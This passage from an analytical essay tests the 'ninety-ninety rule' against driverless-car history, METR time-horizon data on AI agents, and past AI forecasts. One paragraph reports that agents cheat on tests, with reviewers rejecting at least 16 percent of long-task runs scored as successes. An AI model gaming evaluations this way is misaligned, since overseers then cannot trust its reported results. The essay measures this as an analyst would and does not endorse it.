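An average number of years per nine also doesn't show that each nine took the same amount of work. That would require the failure rate to fall steadily as the project goes on. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 271 million in June 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. Under the simple fault model, in which the failure rate is inversely proportional to total operation, the rate should have dropped about fivefold.

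Waymo's rate of injury crashes hardly changed relative to that of human drivers. The insurers' institute found 81 percent fewer injury crashes up to 2024, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), and Waymo's own figure up to June 2026 is 82 percent. The methods differ somewhat, but a fivefold improvement over that time would be hard to miss.

This is partly because other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Waymo counts every crash its cars are in, whoever is at fault, and nearly half of those with injuries are rear-end collisions. The institute found that Waymo's cars rear-end other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers do, but are rear-ended only 40 percent less often. Better software can prevent only some of these crashes. Waymo was also moving into new cities, where driving could expose faults that had not appeared before. Crash rates are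 therefore a poor test of the per-nine claim, though they are good evidence of safety.

### What filled the years

Engineers on the project describe major technical changes as well as many small repairs. In 2009 and 2010, Arnoud said, deep learning was not yet available to the industry. Deep learning trains large neural networks on examples, so engineers don't have to write rules for recognizing things. Google's first deep learning system in production, in 2012, read house numbers in Street View photographs. Using the method in a car was harder, because the car has to recognize a cyclist almost instantly, day or night, without relying on a connection to a data center. By 2014 the engineers could use it to detect pedestrians fast enough to be useful.

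Developers kept changing the design of self-driving cars. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the industry used to build a separate module for each job, such as spotting pedestrians or telling when a light turned green. The modules became impossible to maintain as their number grew, so Waymo merged them into fewer, larger models. Waymo combines cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, because each sensor works in conditions where another does badly.

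Waymo also had to change how it tested its cars. Its engineers found that replaying recorded traffic was inadequate because the recorded cars don't react to the simulated car. If the simulated car brakes suddenly, the car behind it carries on as before. The engineers now use simulations in which the other traffic reacts, so they can simulate events too rare to wait for on the road, such as a driver cutting across three lanes of a freeway. A separate AI system searches real and simulated driving for mistakes. For scenes that call for interpretation, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand at a crash, the car gets hints from a model trained on images and language.

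Waymo also says that simulation and supervised driving can't replace miles with nobody at the wheel, because a human driver may resolve a difficult situation without noticing it. This plausibly explains why the years after 2017 were necessary. The argument also serves the interests of Waymo, whose main American rival, Tesla, relies on cameras and developed its system as a driver's aid.

The dates of other companies' first driverless trips provide a rough test of how much of the time was spent removing rare faults and how much was spent waiting for better machine learning. If waiting was the main cause of delay, companies that started later should have caught up with Waymo, since they could all use the same research. If each company mostly had to find and fix its own faults, each should have needed about as long as Waymo did.

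Waymo took nine years, from 2009 to 2017. Cruise took about seven, from 2013 to 2020, and Argo AI about six, from 2016 to 2022. Tesla took about ten, counting from 2016, when it began selling cars with the hardware it said would be enough for full self-driving. The finish dates span nine years but the durations differ by only about four, which suggests that each company had a lot of its own work to do. Cruise and Argo were somewhat faster, as we would expect if Google spent two or three of its early years without the methods it needed. They may also have been faster because they could hire experienced engineers and learn from Waymo, and four companies are too few to show which explanation is right.

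### Whether each new city starts from the beginning

Waymo took 12 years to open its first area to the public, but it did not have to repeat the whole process in every city. It was in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 and 15 cities by the end of October.

This doesn't prove that Waymo prepares each city faster, because it can work on several at once. A better measure is how long a city stays restricted to selected riders. In San Francisco, about ten months passed between the first paid driverless rides in August 2023 and the end of the waiting list. In San Diego and Tampa, the restricted period lasted six weeks. Waymo began admitting members of the public there at the start of September 2026 (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and announced on October 14 that anyone could ride (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). Later that month, it added nearly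 250 square miles to its service in five cities within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

The cars also seem to drive about as safely in newer cities as in Phoenix, the first one, so most of what the engineers achieved there evidently carried over. They had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin and 0.81 in Atlanta, compared with 0.56 in Phoenix, though Atlanta's figure comes from only about seven crashes.

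Developers still have to do some work in each place. Waymo said its planned launch in Germany would begin with mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars keep encountering situations nobody has prepared them for.

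The company's progress can also reverse. It stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. Hubbard calculates that its California rides in July and August were about 9 percent below June's level and that they reached a record in September.

### The companies that stopped, and Tesla

Waymo's history alone makes success look more certain than it was. Cruise, owned by General Motors, also carried paying passengers in San Francisco without a driver. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the time and money needed to expand.

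We can't say how Cruise's safety compared with Waymo's. The insurers' institute identified 50 crashes involving Cruise vehicles that a person would probably have reported to the police, and 89 involving Waymo's, according to Carrier Management (2026). But the researchers had mileage figures only for Waymo, so they couldn't calculate a crash rate for Cruise.

Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, began operating cars without anyone at the wheel in Miami and Austin in May 2022. It closed that October, after Ford had concluded that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were still a long way off.

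Cruise and Argo both passed the milestone that Waymo reached in 2017, but neither finished. Any average of how long the job takes leaves them out, just as archives of software costs leave out cancelled projects. Anyone forecasting in 2022 when either company would have a nationwide service needed to allow for the possibility that it never would.

Tesla is at a much earlier stage than Waymo. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with employees in the cars. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only in August 2026 that the fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. In early September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). By late November, Waymo's cars were driving a million miles in just over a day.

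In July, Tesla said that its first 380,000 unsupervised miles had involved "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even if "notable" includes every injury, this is weak evidence of safety. Ordinary drivers would have a 24 percent chance of covering 380,000 miles without an injury crash, based on the human rate that Waymo uses for comparison, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

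Later reports are less favorable. Loynds (2026) writes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that Tesla's purpose-built Cybercab had eight crashes in the two months after its service began. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of them happened during driverless service, at no more than about 5 miles per hour, and that the two with injuries were in tests with a driver on board. Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the company's robotaxi crashes are rising faster than its mileage. The numbers are still too small to compare Tesla with Waymo confidently.

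### Is the work nearly done?

Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that self-driving was still nowhere near done. He said there were few driverless cars, they were not yet economical, and companies had moved some of the people involved out of sight into remote operations centers.

Waymo has grown a great deal since, but all three objections still partly apply. Its cars were driving about 6 million miles a week in late November 2026, and Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for roughly one mile in 10,000. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In California alone, remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times that quarter, or about 1,760 times a day.

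Waymo (2026) takes the opposite view: "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality." It has strong evidence for the first half of that sentence. By June, its cars had driven nearly 275 million miles without a driver, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated that a safety test based on deaths would require, and independent researchers agree that its cars crash less often than human drivers.

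So the companies have largely solved driving safely in places they choose, and Karpathy is right that they have not yet replaced drivers in general. Some of what remains is building cars, obtaining permits and cutting costs, which reliability theory doesn't cover. The need for remote help is a better indicator of how much engineering is left. In California, the rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026. If it doesn't fall, a fleet that drives ten times as far will need remote help ten times as often.

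## How success rates of AI agents have risen on tests

AI agents are programs that use a language model to do multi-step tasks, such as fixing software. They are easier to measure than self-driving cars because evaluators can run each new model on the same tasks and count how often it succeeds. If the final improvements needed for reliability take unusually long, these success rates should show it.

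### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure comes from METR, the group that ran the trial with open-source developers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds at a given rate, usually 50 percent. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. To estimate this, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

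The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed longer tasks because most of those behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

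The rate of improvement is better established than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data with different assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

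Agents also cheat on tests, which inflates their measured success rates. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says that on tasks longer than eight hours in the previous set, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had scored as successes. If reviewers rejected 16 percent of the successes of an agent with a measured success rate of 50 percent, its rate would fall to 42 percent.

### From 50 percent to 99.9 percent

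A 50 percent success rate is far from dependable. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple model for estimating how an agent would do on shorter tasks. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would take. The chance of success then halves each time the task length grows by the 50 percent horizon, which is therefore the half-life. If the horizon is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h).

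An agent with a 27-hour horizon has a 25 percent chance of completing a 54-hour task. To have a 90 percent chance, it needs a task no longer than 0.152 times its horizon, or about 4 hours. To have a 99 percent chance, it needs a task no longer than 23 minutes.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^k). Here λ sets the scale, and k determines whether the risk changes as the task goes on. When k is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's earlier formula. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, which means that the risk is highest at the start of a task and then falls. Agents therefore do better on very long tasks than Ord had first calculated,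 and worse on short ones.

| Success rate | Longest task with constant risk | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80 percent | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90 percent | 4.1 hours | 70 minutes |
| 99 percent | 23 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 99.9 percent | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |

METR's published results at 80 percent success are closer to the column with a k of 0.6. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. With the same 50 percent horizon, constant risk would give an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, and a k of 0.6 would give 21 minutes.

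The figures at the bottom of the table are much less reliable. Hamilton's estimate of k for people is 0.37. If that were exactly right, a professional who completes half of all 27-hour tasks would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about one second, which is hard to believe. Hamilton also tried the type of curve that METR uses. It fitted the data slightly better and gave a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long, which would raise the 84 seconds in the table to about half an hour. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull, but he calls horizons at 99 percent "deeply uncertain".

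### How long a nine takes

Both formulas also show how quickly agents become reliable on tasks of a fixed length. Under constant risk, when failures are rare, the failure rate is proportional to the task's length divided by the horizon, so cutting failures tenfold requires a horizon ten times as long. That takes 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at METR's latest rate. With a k of 0.6, the horizon has to grow 46-fold for the same reduction, which takes 5.5 doublings, or 20 months.

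| Rise in success rate on tasks of a fixed length | Months with constant risk | Months with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50 percent | 10 | 16 |
| 50 to 90 percent | 10 | 16 |
| 90 to 99 percent | 12 | 20 |
| 99 to 99.9 percent | 12 | 20 |

On a chart of percentages, progress would seem to stall near the top, even though the agent's failure rate keeps falling by about the same proportion each month. With constant risk, the success rate rises 40 points in the ten months after it reaches 50 percent, but only nine points in the next twelve.

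Whether the last-tenth claim holds for success rates, rather than shares of code, depends on the target. If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, going from 1 to 90 percent takes about 20 months. Going from 90 to 99 percent takes less time than that, another 12 months, but going from 90 to 99.9 percent takes 24.

The per-nine claim holds up better, at least if it refers to calendar time. Under either formula, each nine takes as many months as the last, and 20 months is at the fast end of what Karpathy remembers from Tesla. However, this result assumes that the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) still described the long-run trend as one doubling every six or seven months. At that rate, a nine would take about 22 months with constant risk and 36 with a k of 0.6. Equal time also doesn't mean equal work, because each nine costs more than the last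 if AI companies spend more on computing power and staff every year.

### Where the formulas fail

Difficulty doesn't always rise with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how difficulty depends on the time a task takes a human. They found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. If the risk of failure per minute were constant and failures were rare, an agent would fail about 15 times as often on the longer tasks.

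This makes horizons harder to compare. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a company can't count on making an agent reliable by breaking a half-hour job into two-minute pieces, because the agent may fail on each piece nearly as often as on the whole job.

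Repeated runs of the same task reveal a more basic problem with the idea of a constant risk per minute. METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks.

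So most of the uncertainty is about which tasks an agent can do. This may also explain why the risk of failure seems to fall as a task goes on. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, it soon fails on the unsuitable ones, and the runs still going after an hour are mostly on tasks that suit it. The average risk across the remaining runs then falls even if the risk within each task stays constant.

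Retrying after a failure is therefore less useful than the 50 percent figure suggests, but a past success is more informative. If GPT-5 has even odds on each of the mixed tasks, and it completes a random task from this set once, it has about an 83 percent chance of completing that task again. A company that gives an agent the same job every day could test it on that job and rely on it only if it passes, much as Waymo chooses where its cars drive. The job would have to stay the same, though, because METR's runs repeat each task exactly.

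### Why 99 percent is hard to measure

Analysts disagree about how long a task AI agents can complete at success rates well below 99 percent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For one recent model, thought to be Claude Opus 4.5, the paper estimates an 80 percent horizon of about 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42.

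METR's Thomas Kwa replied that the variation already affects METR's curve, because METR fits it to every run on every task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, and his 80 percent horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Kwa suspected the difference came from tasks for which METR had only estimated the human time. METR had measured human times for only about five of the 30 longest tasks. His explanation is plausible because poor estimates of task length make difficulty look more erratic than it is.

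METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend, because its 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar speeds. This similarity is weak evidence because, as METR acknowledged in January 2026, its curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the two horizons are not fully independent measurements. For example, a change in how often a model succeeds on very hard tasks can move its 80 percent horizon.

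METR says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks of each length to measure a 99 percent horizon directly. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1 percent. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score only 98 percent, and METR would have to report a 99 percent horizon of zero for every model.

The same problem affects any benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5 percent of a test's questions. A model that fails on 5 percent of the other questions scores about 90 percent. A new model that fails a tenth as often scores 94.5 percent, and another tenfold cut in failures raises the score to just under 95 percent. Reliability on the sound questions has improved by two nines, from 95 to 99.95 percent, but the score appears to have stopped rising.

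This happened to some extent with SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can repair real faults in open-source software. A commenter on tdo's post put the best score at about 64 percent in spring 2025 and 75 percent that August. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the automatic tests that OpenAI checked had rejected correct repairs, so errors in the benchmark caused some of the remaining failures. Models had also been trained on some of the problems, which raises scores. A score near the top of such a test doesn't show how often the agent would fail on sound, unfamiliar tasks.

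### Scores that have risen quickly

Scores on some harder tests have risen very fast but are still well below the maximum. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent in November 2026. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, the best score rose from 8 percent in early 2025 to 74.2 percent in November 2026, though the later model could use tools.

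These are large gains in what AI can do, but they are little evidence of how it will do on the last tenth. The failure rate on the Remote Labor Index fell from 97.5 to 58.7 percent, which is less than a quarter of a nine. On Humanity's Last Exam it fell from 92 to about 26 percent, just over half a nine. Neither score has reached 90 percent, where the ninety-ninety rule would predict trouble.

### Success on real work

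Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often take it to mean that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR warns against this reading. Its tasks have clear instructions and include everything the agent needs to know, and a program can usually check the answer. An employee's work depends more on past conversations, familiarity with the code and the judgment of other people.

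OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at agents doing research work inside the company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79 percent of checks on the training of new models, but failed on 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models. The 46 percent figure suggests a 50 percent horizon of a little under three hours, about a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks.

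The gap is larger at 80 percent success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that estimates he extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer than internal data from OpenAI and Google showed. According to Faisal, Naam's horizons for the real work are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. If agents complete 46 percent of three-hour tasks, constant risk implies an 80 percent horizon of about 52 minutes. The revised formula, with a k of 0.6, implies about 22 minutes, which is again much closer to the horizons for real work.

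Naam's multiples are less certain than the horizons. He had no METR measurements of these models' 80 percent horizons, so he estimated them from the models' scores on a different index. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees gave the agents may have been impossible. If a tenth of them were, an agent would need to complete 89 percent of the rest to score 80 percent overall, and its horizon would look much too short. But OpenAI also reported that agents do worse on real work than on METR's original tasks, so that finding doesn't depend on Naam's estimates.

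Agents are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff judged the results. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use, but that the best model was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

AI agents are further behind on physical work. METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Even on a computer, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that depend on seeing the screen than for software tasks.

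METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, particularly where failure is serious or hard to detect. It also warns that an agent that needs help half as often may not save half the labor, because the remaining failures can be harder to resolve.

A success rate per task also doesn't show how often someone has to step in. Suppose a robot handles 500 parts in a shift and succeeds with 99 percent of them. It fails about five times per shift, and its chance of finishing a shift without a failure is below 1 percent. If it notices each failure and sets the part aside, a worker can collect the failed parts at the end of the shift. If each failure jams the production line, someone has to stay nearby.

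## Forecasts about AI and robots checked against what happened

Few forecasters mention the ninety-ninety rule by name, so a forecast counts for or against the rule only if the forecaster reasoned in a similar way, allowing for a long stretch of work between a good demonstration and a dependable product. The people who made the best-known forecasts about driverless cars did not allow for that work.

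### Driverless cars that seemed nearly ready

In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, told a TED conference that his 11-year-old son would be due for a driving test in about four and a half years, and that his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", according to MyJoyOnline's *Google wants self-drive cars by 2020*. In late 2019, when the test came due, Waymo was offering driverless rides only to selected passengers near Phoenix.

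ITPro's *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020* makes clear that the remark was partly a joke. Urmson's reasons were about why the world needs driverless cars. He said that crashes kill some 1.2 million people a year and that the driver is the least reliable part of a car. Neither point helps estimate how long the engineering will take. Doubling the time he forecast, as the overrun claim suggests, would have moved the date to early 2024. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone a few months later, but teenagers in most of the country still needed a license.

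Urmson later made a more modest forecast than his first, which had required driverless cars to replace ordinary driving. As chief executive of Aurora Innovation, another self-driving company, he expected driverless services in certain communities within five years, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?* He said this after leaving Google in 2016, so Waymo met the deadline when it opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020.

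Even specialists could mistake a good demonstration for a nearly finished product. Karpathy told Patel that in about 2014 a friend who worked on Google's self-driving cars arranged for him to ride in one around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close to ready.

Rodney Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) reprints a 2017 list of 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by senior executives at car makers and other companies. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks doesn't call a car self-driving if it relies on remote staff, so a more lenient judge might decide that a few did come true. The executives were also relying on the same technology at the same time, so their 18 failed forecasts are much weaker evidence than 18 independent failures would be.

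Elon Musk's recent forecasts for Tesla failed sooner. In October 2025 he said the company's robotaxi service in Austin, which had started with 30 cars, would have 500 by the end of the year. In November he said the fleet would double, which implies about 60. He had also wanted the service to reach Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but according to Brooks it reached none of them.

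The ninety-ninety rule is a warning against errors like these, but its usual advice, to double the estimate, would not have been enough to correct Urmson's first forecast or the executives' earliest ones, some of which were already seven years overdue.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks keeps the longest public record of sceptical forecasts. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050, just after he turns 95. He labels each prediction in one of three ways. "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2028" means by that year, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defines as not before 2050. When a date arrives, he marks the prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

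He had been watching AI and robotics for 42 years when he made the predictions, and his reasoning resembles the ninety-ninety rule. He writes that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong by assuming they move together. His correct predictions therefore give the rule some support.

However, a "no earlier than" prediction is much easier to get right than an ordinary forecast. It fails only if the event happens before the stated date, and it is correct even if the event never happens. A forecaster could therefore have built an excellent record so far by giving distant dates for every ambitious product.

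| Brooks's 2018 prediction | Earliest date he allowed | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi service in one major city with free choice of stops | 2032 | Waymo since 2024, with remote help |
| A robot that carries a package from the van to inside the front door | 2025 in a laboratory, 2028 in use | No plausible demonstration |
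| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | No dependable demonstration of even one task |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 in a laboratory, 2030 as a product | No demonstration |
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 | Large language models, in 2023 |

Brooks's predictions about robots are his clearest successes, although he also judges what counts as a demonstration. In 2019 a car maker and a robot company filmed a humanoid robot getting out of a van and delivering a package up three steps. Seven years later, Brooks (2026) writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the industry is not much closer to making even that film a reality. The wheeled robots that deliver food need at least three people per delivery: one to load the food, one to take it out and one to take over remotely when something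 goes wrong.

In that summer 2026 review, Brooks settled seven predictions before their dates, including the 50-city entry. He relaxed his definition to allow remote help, and reasoned that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But by the end of October Waymo was in 15 cities, so it needs to grow only a little over threefold to reach 50. Brooks will probably still be right, because adding 35 cities in 14 months would be very fast, but his margin is smaller than he thought, and Waymo had passed his 2026 estimate within about three months.

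He has not relaxed the definition for his prediction about driverless taxis that let passengers choose where they are picked up and dropped off. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. He doesn't count it as a miss, because people answer passengers' calls, send the cars instructions and, through an app called Honk, go out to close doors that passengers left open. He also complains that the cars often won't drop him at his house.

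Companies did promise something more independent. In January, though, Brooks repeated a belief that the cars need remote instructions every few miles, but California's figures show one stop for remote help every 204 miles. Those figures may leave out cases where staff help a moving car, but most rides evidently finish without a stop for help. If remote help doesn't disqualify a service from the 50-city entry, it shouldn't disqualify one here, and this prediction was eight years too pessimistic.

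Brooks also wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel. That looked wrong within months, when Tesla put its Cybercab into driverless service, though Brooks could reply that a small service with several early crashes isn't a realistic deployment.

Brooks thinks he was a little too optimistic overall. He had expected governments to pay for basic research on robots that care for elderly people, and they didn't. He also expected that by 2025 there would be products that could hold a conversation and remember it over the long term, and in January he judged that these still didn't exist. He now says his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots are "in real danger" because nobody has demonstrated such a robot. Those were "no earlier than" predictions, which a delay can't make wrong, so he evidently treats the dates as estimates too.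 As estimates, several of his dates for robots look too early, even though readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

### Chess and Hofstadter's law

Cautious forecasts about AI have also been wrong. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed a law harsher than Cargill's, under which a job always takes longer than you estimate, "even when you take into account Hofstadter's law". Taken literally, the law makes every estimate too short, so stretching ten years to twenty would still not be enough.

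Hofstadter's example was computer chess. Early researchers had expected a computer to be world champion within ten years, and ten years later that still seemed more than ten years away. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 18 years after the book. So Hofstadter was right that chess would take longer than people expected. Someone who doubled the usual ten-year estimate in 1979 would have missed by only two years.

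In the same book he speculated, wrongly, that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess and want to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess. Anyone who believed him would have expected no computer champion until somebody built a general intelligence, and so would have predicted a date far too late. He overestimated how much of the human mind chess required, which has little to do with how long the last tenth of the work takes.

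### Forecasts about mathematics

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI's best scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of school competition problems his group had compiled. The best score at the time was 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7 percent by June 30, 2022, and just over 50 percent by 2025. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports that it was already 50.3 percent on June 30, 2022.

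Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, set a new record on the day the forecasts fell due, and the forecasts turned out to be far too low. If they had fallen due a day earlier, when the record was about 7 percent, they would have been slightly too high.

Better forecasters also underestimated AI's progress. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The group gave AI only about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50.3 percent on the MATH dataset by 2026. The record reached 69.6 percent in June 2023 and 94.8 percent by the start of 2025, according to *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus (Barnett, 2021).

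The ninety-ninety rule doesn't explain this. Hypermind, the platform that ran the contest, recruits people who typically work from trends, base rates and expert opinion, and the forecasts covered the climb from 7 to 50 percent, far below the last tenth that the rule describes. Progress was still quick when AI neared the top of the scale. The failure rate fell from 49.7 percent in June 2022 to 5.2 percent by the start of 2025, an almost tenfold drop, or nearly one nine, in 30 months.

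Forecasting improved once people knew that such jumps were possible. In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecast by listing specific improvements that might raise the score, and the result a year later was close to the middle of his range (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*).

Forecasters in the 2021 contest overestimated AI's progress at recognizing small pictures altered to fool it. They expected a score of 70.4 percent, but progress was somewhat slower. This benchmark measures robustness, which is closer to dependability than the ability to solve hard problems is. It is only one benchmark, but it suggests that the same forecasters could be too pessimistic about what AI can do and too optimistic about how hard it is to fool.

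### The olympiad gold medal

A larger test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Some were experts in the relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on many kinds of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that had answers by 2025.

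In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

The AI systems that won gold in 2025 all failed on the hardest of the six problems. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems got full marks a year later. Six problems are too few to show that a system is dependable, but going from five solved problems to six clearly took less time than getting to five.

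The forecasters were too optimistic on the tournament's questions about physical technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Machines captured 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, but the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

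The comparison is useful because the forecasts come from one tournament and were made in the same few months. The superforecasters underestimated AI and overestimated machines that have to be built, so general pessimism can't explain both errors. However, the climate results depended on prices, subsidies and demand, and a plant can fall behind a forecast for lack of funding even when its engineering is finished.

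### Karpathy's decade of agents

Karpathy's forecast is the best test of the rule for software, because he reasoned explicitly from self-driving cars. In October 2025 he told Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He meant agents that a company could use like employees or interns. He said these would need more intelligence, better use of computers and the ability to remember what people tell them, and that solving all this would take about ten years. He reached that figure by averaging out some 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

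When Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a small chatbot, coding agents kept misunderstanding its unusual design and adding code he didn't want, so he found them "not net useful" for the job. He said their weakness at writing new kinds of code was one reason his AI timelines were longer than other people's.

Patel questioned the comparison with cars. He suggested that much of the delay in self-driving came from having to develop basic perception and common sense, which today's models already provide. Using AI in a new field might then be more like taking a finished driverless car to another city. Karpathy doubted that the models already provided so much, because they still had many gaps. He agreed that software would spread faster, since "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

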